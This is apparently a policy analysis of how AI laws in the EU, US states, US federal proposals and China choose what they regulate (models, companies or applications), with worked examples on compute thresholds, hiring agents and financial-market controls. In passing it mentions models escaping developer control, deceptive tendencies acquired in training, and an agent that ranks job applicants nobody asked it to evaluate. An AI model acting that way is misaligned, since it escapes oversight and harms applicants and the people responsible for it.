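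The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an engrossed version that predates the bill's enactment, gives more detail on the audit, which starts in 2028. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and determines whether it has substantially complied with the law. The audit examines the company and does not require the auditor to test the model independently or observe how it interacts with other agents.

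The California law and the Illinois bill also define *catastrophic risk* in a way that excludes most harms between agents. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. In that incident, a frontier model must help substantially with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. Suppose pricing agents overcharge two million households by $600 a year each. The loss totals $1.2 billion, but it comes from many small purchases rather than a single incident, and charging high prices is not on the list of conduct.

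### A model between the thresholds

The gap between the EU and US lines is wide enough for a very large model to fall into. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token of training text, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the total is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

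| Rule | Threshold | Does the model exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 (indicative) | Yes, 360 times over |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 (presumption) | Yes, 3.6 times over |
| California, New York and Illinois, frontier model | 10^26 | No, it reaches 36% |

The developer would have the full set of safety duties under EU law but none under the three states' laws. Even $50 billion in revenue would not change that, because the revenue test applies only to companies that already count as frontier developers. With the same number of parameters, the model would need about 42 trillion training tokens to exceed the US threshold.

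The formula covers only the main training run. SB 53 also counts the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and feedback. If later training made up 20% of the total, the total would be 4.5 × 10^25 operations, still below the US threshold.

Two models of the same advertised size can also have very different legal duties if their architectures differ. The formula assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token, but many models use only some of them. If this model used a tenth, its training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, and it would fall below the EU's systemic-risk line as well.

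### Federal measures

The United States has no comparable federal statute. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government has gone further. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

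The regulated unit here is the model, but outsiders have little chance of finding out exactly which models qualify. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 focuses on companies. It is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These commitments resemble the Illinois audit, but no statute requires them.

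Members of Congress have put forward three stronger proposals, and none of them was law on December 4, 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would leave stronger state laws in place. Their differences affect what the government would regulate:

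- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which makes the model the regulated unit.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

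The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering harms between agents, since a third party could be the owner of another agent. The rule would be easiest to apply when one model's action clearly caused the loss, and much harder when the loss came from two pricing agents that each made a sensible decision. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

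### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law on advanced AI should use the characteristics of companies as its main trigger. Their sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

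Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the main purpose of such a law, at least for now, is to help the public and the government learn about new risks from the most advanced systems. Five to ten US firms produce these systems, so on this view it makes sense to concentrate on those firms. Someone who mainly wants to protect people from bad loan decisions has little reason to accept this view of the law's purpose, and the proposal leaves out narrow systems like those used for such decisions.

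They then argue that training compute is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which worked through a problem before answering, and a much smaller version that outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding. The smaller version was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Models of this kind also improve when they have more computing power during use, which a training threshold does not measure. Even training compute is hard to define, because lawmakers have to decide whether to count, for example, failed runs or the computing that produced artificial training data.

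This premise has held up well. SB 53 partly settles the question of which computing to count by including later training, but it still leaves out computing done when the model is used.

They also claim that no other property of a model would make a better trigger. If a law applied only to models with dangerous capabilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those capabilities. Experts also disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them. In the EU, however, the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities and can now evaluate models itself. This weakens developers' incentive not to look but doesn't remove it, because the Commission will often depend on what developers have found.

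The premise most relevant to agents is that some serious risks do not come from any single model. A competitor may steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee may sabotage a company's safety systems. A developer may also run many models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. A rule for the company could cover this combination, which a threshold for individual models would miss. But their examples involve models that one developer controls, so the argument does not carry over to agents that belong to thousands of unrelated owners.

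They also reject regulating uses as the main alternative, because users can rarely detect a deceptive tendency that a model acquired in training, and because rules on uses can be very broad. For example, they argue that a Texas bill, HB 1709, could have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

Finally, they say that companies change more slowly than models, so legislators would have to update a spending threshold less often. Regulating the company would also spare regulators from deciding when an altered model counts as a new one, because a covered company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found in any of its models. They compare this with finance, where many rules depend on an institution's size because its products change quickly and a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

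A developer might try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that the few firms at the frontier could hardly do this unnoticed. SB 53 addresses the same problem by counting a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates.

The premises are a good argument for duties that cover the whole company, but a weaker one for dropping the model from the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves describe a model trigger combined with company duties as a possible intermediate step, and California enacted a similar law less than three months after their paper appeared.

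### Small companies with capable agents

The most serious objection is that a small company can deploy a very capable agent. It can do so in two ways.

A developer can train a model for much less than $1 billion. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, the example model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would take 25 million chip-hours and cost $50 million. The developer could spend another $500 million on salaries and experiments and still fall below the sample trigger, even though the model would exceed the EU's threshold.

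More often, a small company releases an agent without training a model. It rents or downloads one and adds tools and instructions. AlienChat's developers worked this way, and the OpenClaw foundation doesn't need to train a model either. Neither a training threshold nor a high spending threshold would apply to organizations like these.

California's legislature recognised part of the problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, but argue that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and so would still need rules. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate the rest.

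Their reply is fair but limited. If the small company rents its model from a large developer, rules for the large developer still help, because the developer can change the model or cut off a dangerous customer. If the small company has downloaded the model, the developer can do neither. A legislator could lower the spending threshold to $1 million, but the law would then cover many ordinary software businesses and lose the advantage of supervising only a few firms.

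### Ten thousand agents on one smaller model

The invented platform shows what both approaches miss. Suppose all 10,000 agents run on one model with 300 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens. Its training took 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Its developer has $200 million in annual revenue and spends $300 million a year on research and development.

The EU would treat the model as general-purpose, so its developer would have to provide documentation and follow the copyright rules. The developer would have systemic-risk duties only if the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk. The three state laws would not apply, and the model would not meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger.

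The number of agents does not affect any of these tests. If each agent processes 2 million tokens a day, at about two operations per parameter for each token, the platform performs 1.2 × 10^22 operations a day. After 750 days it has used as much computing as the model's training, but none of the agents' computing counts towards a training threshold.

Lower thresholds alone would not solve the problem. If 2,000 of the agents each set prices for a shop that sells 50 items a day, and they keep charging €10 instead of €9 as in the earlier pricing example, customers overpay by €100,000 a day, or €36.5 million a year. Testing the model against a fixed rival would not reveal this. A review of the developer's staff, security and internal controls would not reveal it either, because the shops belong to other people.

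Duties on the developer are more useful when the harm comes from many agents behaving identically. If 10,000 agents switch to the same energy supplier at the same moment, the model they share is a likely cause, and one change to it could affect them all. A developer that hosts the model may also notice thousands of similar requests arriving together, but it can't if the agents' owners run downloaded copies on their own machines.

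The Commission's power to designate a model comes closest in these laws to a test based on how widely people use the model. The criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act include a model's reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the internal market once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The platform has 10,000 agents but only 3,000 owners, so it would not bring the model to that threshold by itself. If the model had enough other customers and the Commission designated it, the developer would have to assess systemic risks, including any that arise from interactions with other AI systems. The platform's operator would still have no duties under these rules.

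## The application as the regulated unit

Laws that regulate applications impose duties on uses that can seriously harm someone, such as hiring or lending, whatever the size of the underlying model. They treat an application that writes birthday poems differently from one that rejects job applicants, even if both use the same model. The tests for models and their developers don't depend on how a model is used, so they can't make this distinction.

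The main argument for regulating the application is that harm depends on use and often can't be measured without knowing the use. Suppose a program reads job applications from 200 men and 100 women and picks 60 of the men (30%) and 21 of the women (21%) for interview. The women's selection rate is 0.7 times the men's. New York City requires employers to obtain an independent audit with ratios like this one before they use certain automated hiring tools. An auditor could not calculate the ratio from the model alone, because the ratio also depends on the job, the applicants and the program's instructions.

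Rules for particular uses of AI don't affect most software, and they can build on existing law. Employment law, for example, already defines unfair hiring and who may complain about it. But someone has to know what the system is being used for, and an agent's owner can change that with a one-sentence instruction.

### Two routes to high-risk status in the EU

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Those outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The system may adapt after deployment, but this isn't required. An email filter that deletes everything older than 90 days follows a rule that a person wrote, so it infers nothing. The definition easily covers an agent that works out which messages need a reply.

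The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system becomes high-risk. One, based on product safety law, covers AI systems that are safety components of certain products, such as lifts, or are such products themselves, as some medical devices are. The product must also need an assessment by an outside body.

The other route is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, grouped into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area count. For example, the list includes scoring a person's creditworthiness but not a company's.

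Both routes depend on the *intended purpose*, the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. The provider must classify the system before putting it on the market, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. According to the European Commission, adding a human who makes the final decision does not change the system's class, because human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems.

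A provider can still exempt a system with a listed use if the system does one of four limited jobs:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves work that a person has already finished.
- It detects departures from past decision-making patterns, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result.
- It prepares for an assessment that comes later.

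A system that converts CVs into a single file format would qualify for the exemption, but one that sorts them into "useful" and "less useful" would not. The exemption never covers *profiling*, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work. The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system.

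Developers can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. Suppose one agent converts CVs, another extracts the qualifications and a third ranks the candidates. The draft guidelines treat all three as one high-risk system, even if the first would be exempt on its own. They explicitly extend this principle to agentic systems whose linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Agents with unrelated owners that happen to interact on a platform usually have no such joint purpose, so the principle would seldom apply to them.

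In the draft's examples, a tool that ranks self-employed people for consumers on an online platform is high-risk because the ranking affects their access to work, but a tool that compares tenders is not, as long as it evaluates the offers and does not in effect select or exclude the people who made them. An agent choosing a plumber could easily both rank the plumbers and compare their offers.

### Agents without a category of their own

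The European Commission sees no need for a separate legal category for agents. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically combines a general-purpose model with some form of interface, which makes it an AI system. The Act's existing definitions and its rules for systems and models therefore cover agents. The word "agent" has no legal definition, and people use it for quite different things.

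This position on coverage is reasonable, because a new category would need its own boundary, and developers would soon argue about whether a chatbot with one search tool fell inside it. But the Act can cover an agent and still require very little of its provider. If the agent is not high-risk, the provider is mainly subject to a set of bans, including one on harmful manipulation, and to transparency rules, which have applied since August 2026 to agents that interact with people or generate content. If two purchasing agents bargain only with each other, their providers don't have to make them disclose that they are AI.

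The Commission calls its views "only preliminary" and has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. Legislators added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act in July 2026, but only to a list of codes for the technologies an outside assessor is competent to assess.

### General-purpose agents and disclaimers

The draft guidelines would make it harder for providers of general assistants to avoid the high-risk duties by leaving every listed use out of the intended purpose. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of its intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help if the provider's examples or advertising promoted it. Any limits would have to be clear, concrete and consistent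 in all the provider's materials.

On this reading, an all-purpose assistant is high-risk by default, which goes further than Gardhouse and colleagues' conclusion that most agents are not necessarily high-risk. The provider can either meet the high-risk requirements or exclude every listed use, which is much cheaper. The draft calls for clear descriptions, not technical barriers, so a provider could write "not for recruitment" throughout its website even if it expected some customers to ignore it.

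The European Commission published the guidelines in draft on May 19, 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* gives July 23 as the closing date for comments. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* says the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but the Commission does not appear to have done so by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

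### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postpones the duties for listed uses by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and those for the product route by a year, to August 2, 2028.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Providers that follow official standards are legally presumed to comply with the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The October 2026 update of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

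The delay may last longer for products that are already on sale. If a provider launches a type of system before the duties begin, they apply to it only once its design changes significantly. An office agent launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for some time, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Agents change often, so the exemption may be short, but it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change.

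The Omnibus also rewrote Article 25(2), which deals with a change of provider. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system but must cooperate with the new one. The amended text specifies that it must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. A provider that doesn't cooperate can now face a fine.

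None of this applies if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The 2024 Act already had a similar opt-out. Together with the draft guidelines, the opt-out gives sellers of general agents a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses, because a clear exclusion can keep the product out of the high-risk class and free the seller from having to help a customer who ignores it.

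The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising two groups of AI systems. The first consists of systems built on a general-purpose model where the same company or corporate group develops both, with exceptions such as regulated products and critical infrastructure. The second consists of systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. According to Digital Policy Alert, these powers begin on August 2, 2026.

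The AI Office can inspect companies' premises, make their commitments binding, fine them and order them to give it access to their systems. If a company obstructs it, the Office can also charge the company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. For a company with €3.65 billion in annual turnover, or €10 million a day, that is up to €500,000 a day.

Under this arrangement, who supervises an agent depends on whether the company selling it also made the underlying model. The AI Office supervises an agent that OpenAI sells and builds on its own model, but a national authority normally supervises a nearly identical agent that a start-up sells and builds on a model rented from OpenAI.

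### Services offered to the public in China

China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to those who use generative AI to offer content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the domestic public. The measures therefore cover a public chatbot run by two people but not a model that a bank runs only for its own staff.

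The line makes sense because the rules are largely about what the public sees, and the public doesn't see the output of a model in a laboratory. Providers bear the same responsibility as producers of online content and must act when their services generate something illegal. The line also protects research. A draft from April 2023 mentioned research and development alongside use, but the final version dropped this and added the exclusion.

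Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment. In practice, the authorities run two procedures:

- **Filing** is for a company that offers its own model to the public. The company submits a security assessment and other material, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) decides whether to accept it. Security requirements from 2024 told companies to test at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them.
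- **Registration** is for an application that calls a model somebody else has already filed. The CAC's local offices handle it, and it is usually lighter because the model has already been through the full procedure.

At the end of 2024, the CAC counted 302 filed services and 105 registered applications.

People often call the first procedure "model filing", but offering a service to the public triggers it. The same model needs no filing while it stays inside a company. Under Chinese law, the service therefore determines who is covered, but the review of a filing mostly concerns the model.

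One weakness of registration, which AlienChat illustrates, is that tests on the underlying model do not cover the instructions an application's developer adds. AlienChat ran on a foreign model, so it could have used this lighter procedure only if someone had filed that model in China.

### Why Doubao and Qwen withdrew user-made agents

Newer Chinese rules apply to a particular kind of relationship with the user. The Interim Measures for the Administration of Artificial Intelligence Anthropomorphic Interaction Services took effect on July 15, 2026. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reports that they cover services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication "to provide sustained emotional interaction". Customer service bots, workplace assistants and tools for education or research are outside the rules as long as they do not involve such interaction. (China also issued a policy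 specifically on agents in 2026.)

Two of the country's largest chatbot apps withdrew their custom agents within days of each other. ByteDance's Doubao took its agent feature offline on July 15. Alibaba's Qwen announced that it would disable humanlike and user-made agents on July 10 and its broader agent functions on July 15. Users of both apps had been able to give an agent a name, a personality and a task, so they could use the same feature to make tutors, assistants and companions.

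Doubao attributed the change to "product function adjustments", and the connection with the new rules is inferred from the timing. The rules are still a plausible explanation, because an app's operator can't know in advance whether a user-made history tutor will become a confidant after three weeks of conversation. The operator would have to monitor every agent to tell which ones the rules cover, and removing the whole feature is simpler. If this is what happened, users also lost many agents unrelated to companionship because of rules about companionship.

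### Hiring, credit and companions in US states

Several US states also regulate uses, often without requiring a developer to classify its product in advance. Since January 2026, Illinois civil rights law has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring. Employers must also tell applicants about their use of AI. These duties are the same whether an employer screens applicants with a general chatbot or specialised software.

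From January 1, 2027, California's privacy regulations require the businesses they cover to notify people before using automated technology for decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. These businesses must often let people opt out as well. The rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so they might not cover a lender whose staff genuinely review each automated recommendation.

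California's SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, has been in force since January 2026. Its definition includes systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", so a product's capabilities matter as well as its seller's intentions. Operators need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must regularly remind known minors that they are talking to a machine. Bots used only for customer service or business operations are exempt, but a general assistant that some people use for spreadsheets and others for companionship would have trouble qualifying.

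Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which regulated "high-risk" systems, was supposed to be the broadest of these laws. It was due to start on June 30, 2026, but on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced it before it took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law starts on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

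Colorado's replacement for its AI Act applies to automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a person. Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* reports that the technology must process personal data and use computation to generate output. Almost any office agent with access to CVs fits that description. The law covers job applicants and employees who live in Colorado, according to Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*.

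The law's trigger has changed less than the new terms suggest, because Colorado's 2024 Act already defined a high-risk system as one that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making it. The larger change is in what companies must examine. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law drops the requirement for impact assessments, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that it also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review.

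These duties protect a person who knows that a decision went against them. They are less useful for detecting a pattern across hundreds of applicants, which an assessment of the system could have found. An applicant who asks for a review won't learn that women advanced at 0.7 times the men's rate.

### An office agent that screens job applicants

A retailer subscribes to a general office agent that handles email, calendars and documents. A manager connects the agent to the recruitment inbox and tells it to score each of the 400 applications out of ten and list the best 20. The agent's code stays the same, and the retailer has never developed software.

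This use will clearly count as high-risk once the EU's high-risk duties begin. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, and the draft guidelines include scores and rankings that a recruiter can override. The exemption for limited tasks would not apply, because the agent evaluates applicants and is probably profiling them.

It is harder to say who the provider is. Under the draft guidelines, that depends largely on what the agent's seller has written:

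| The seller's materials | Probable provider of the high-risk system | The retailer's role |
|---|---|---|
| Promise help with "any office task" and exclude nothing | The seller | Deployer |
| Exclude hiring in the terms of service, but show CV ranking in a demonstration video | The seller | Deployer |
| Clearly exclude hiring everywhere | The retailer, if its instruction changed the intended purpose | Provider |

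In the last case, the retailer would have to manage the system's risks, write its technical documentation and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. It would also need written agreements with the suppliers of the model and tools, except the makers of free open-source tools. If the seller used the opt-out in Article 25(2) and refused to help, the retailer would have to document a product that it did not build and cannot inspect.

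The condition in that row is legally uncertain. DLA Piper (2026) sets out the argument that the user of a general-purpose system determines its specific use and may therefore take on the provider's duties. But the Act defines intended purpose by the provider's materials, and a manager's typed instruction doesn't change those materials. On that reading, the retailer has misused the product, and possibly nobody has the provider's duties for a high-risk system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle the question.

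Treating users as providers could also duplicate work. If 30 of the 3,000 owners on the hypothetical platform used the same type of agent to screen applicants, each would have to assess the same product without knowing it as well as the seller does. If the seller were the provider, it could do one assessment for all of them, although it would know less about each owner's instructions.

Colorado's law avoids most of this. If the retailer is hiring there in 2027, coverage depends mainly on whether the agent's scores materially influence its decisions. They almost certainly do if the manager reads only the 20 applications on the list. The seller's advertising matters much less, and an ordinary employer can carry out the retailer's duties. In China, the 2023 measures would apply to the seller if it offered the agent to the public, but the retailer's internal screening would not itself be a public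 service.

### Uses that nobody chose

An agent can also end up in a listed use that nobody requested. Suppose the retailer's manager doesn't ask for the applicants to be scored, but writes, "Clear the recruitment inbox and fill my six free slots on Thursday with interviews." There are 400 applications, so the agent ranks the applicants to decide whom to invite. The seller excluded hiring and the manager was thinking about a calendar, so neither of them decided to have an AI system evaluate candidates.

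Agents are the most difficult problem for laws that regulate applications. The EU's classification requires a provider to describe a system's uses before selling it, but users choose an agent's tasks afterwards and the agent chooses many of the steps. On the hypothetical platform, an agent can combine three of the 400 tools in more than 10 million ways, too many for any provider to review. The provider must either describe the purpose narrowly and miss some of what the agent does, or describe it broadly and take on high-risk duties for a product that mostly arranges meetings.

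A defender of these laws can reply that they need to list only the dangerous uses, as Annex III already does. A provider could build its agent to recognise when a task falls under one of the listed uses, and to stop or ask for approval. In the calendar example, the agent would pause before ranking the applicants. The agent would miss some cases, but this approach is probably the best available for harms that legislators already know about. The draft guidelines would encourage it more if they gave credit for technical barriers as well as clear descriptions.

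Another possible solution is the Omnibus's ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026, on companies selling AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers systems for which such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards against it, and a disclaimer alone would not be enough.

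Legislators could write a similar rule for general agents, since some customers will foreseeably use them to screen applicants. Enforcement would be harder, though, because an inspector can recognise a prohibited image on sight, while an unfair ranking may become visible only after the agent has scored hundreds of people.

Neither solution helps when a harmful use is missing from the list. Retail pricing is not in Annex III, so the two shops' pricing agents would not be high-risk no matter how much their customers overpaid. The Commission can add uses to the list, but only within the eight existing areas, and ordinary shopping is not one of them. Even if legislators added retail pricing, each provider would assess only its own agent and would miss harm caused by the two agents interacting.

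## Rules by sector: finance and medicine

Financial regulators have dealt with interacting software for much longer than AI legislators have. Computers set the price, size or timing of most professional orders, and they react to one another within fractions of a second. Financial regulators therefore regulate several units at once. Medical regulators have mostly regulated only the device, which they assess for a stated use.

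| Unit in finance | Main duties | Duty-holder |
|---|---|---|
| Trading algorithm | Tests before use and after significant changes | The firm that trades with it |
| Firm | Limits on orders, live monitoring, a way to cancel everything | The firm, or the broker that gives it access |
| Trading venue | Checks on members' systems, trading halts | The exchange or other operator |
| Market | Common price bands and pauses | The exchanges together, under a regulator |

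### Duties for algorithms and firms

The second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), the EU's main law on securities trading, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer determines details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, interprets this broadly. Under its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a firm is still covered if software chose the price, even when a trader approves every order by hand. Coverage depends on what the software does, so a ten-line program can count as well as a neural network.

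The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6, sets out the detailed duties for firms. A firm must test a new algorithm away from the live market, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its use. The firm must also limit in advance how many securities the algorithm may trade, how large its orders and positions may be, and how many venues it may use.

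Before connecting to a venue, the firm must also carry out *conformance testing*, which checks that the algorithm works properly with the venue's matching logic (the rules that pair buyers with sellers) and processes the venue's data correctly. The firm repeats the test before a material update to the algorithm and after a material change to the venue's systems. The test covers compatibility with the venue, so an algorithm can pass it and still react badly to other traders' algorithms.

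Once trading starts, automatic controls must block orders that exceed limits on price, value or volume. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and the firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. The firm must also test every year whether its systems can handle twice the highest volumes of the previous six months.

A firm that buys an algorithm remains fully responsible for it. The AI Act is much less clear about the retailer whose office agent screened job applicants, because who had the duties depended on the seller's advertising. ESMA also says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component or replacing a data supplier. It warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

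The US market access rule, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5, focuses on the broker through which orders reach an exchange. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*. According to the text in Nasdaq's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, the broker's controls must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, and its chief executive must certify the whole system every year.

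Suppose a broker sets a customer's limit at $10 million, and the customer's faulty software tries to buy $20 million of shares in 400 equal orders. The broker's system accepts the first 200 and rejects the rest. The broker does not need to know how the customer's software works or why it failed, which makes this kind of control attractive for regulating AI agents.

The rule helps only if the limits work. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight's controls were inadequate and fined it $12 million, in the first case under the rule.

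### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Neither set of duties fully addresses the flash crash in US share prices one afternoon in 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises a joint report in which staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the events.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. The value of orders waiting to buy the E-Mini, a contract that tracks the S&P 500 index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

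At 2:32 a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on its shares. Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished in 20 minutes. The group had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using several methods, some of which took price into account.

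The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, whose software trades very quickly and avoids holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then began to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they reduced their holdings by about 2,000 contracts but traded nearly 140,000, many of them with one another. The rising volume made the fund's algorithm sell faster. For example, if traders passing the same contracts around raise volume from 20,000 to 60,000 contracts a minute, a 9% target rises from 1,800 to 5,400, even though no new long-term buyer has appeared.

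The E-Mini fell 3% in those four minutes and another 1.7% in the 15 seconds before 2:45:28. Waiting buy orders had fallen to $58 million. At that point an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Some buyers returned, and the price began to recover, although the fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

Many firms' systems had paused automatically after the sudden falls so that staff could check for errors. Each pause was sensible, but so many firms paused or withdrew at once that some individual shares then had almost no buyers. Sell orders met "stub quotes", placeholder prices that market makers posted far from the real price because they were required to quote a price. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their earlier prices, some at a cent and some at $100,000. The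 exchanges later cancelled them. The Dow, which had been down nearly 1,000 points, closed 348 points lower.

The CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, concluded that "there was no one culprit". Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, uses the crash as a precedent for harm in which no individual system malfunctions. This is right in that the fund's algorithm followed its settings. But setting it to ignore the price in a nervous market was a poor choice, which a careful reviewer could have noticed before the sale. A test that replayed recorded market data would have missed the rest of the crash, because recorded trades do not change in response to additional selling.

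### Price bands and halts

Regulators first responded by changing the rules for the market. From June 2010, trading in any S&P 500 share paused for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. The SEC extended this to more shares and some funds in September, and soon afterwards banned stub quotes. It had proposed the market access rule in January, before the crash.

In 2013 the exchanges began to replace the pauses with *price bands*. For the shares of most large companies, the band normally extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. A share that has averaged $40 can trade between $38 and $42, so nobody can sell it for a cent. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, it pauses for five minutes. The crash had not reached any of the thresholds for halting the whole market, and regulators lowered those too. A 7% fall in the S&P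 500 now normally stops all share trading for 15 minutes, as happened four times in March 2020.

A trading halt helps when people can use the time to work out what a security is worth, but it can make related securities harder to value. On August 24, 2015, price bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses, and traders struggled to value funds whose underlying shares were not trading.

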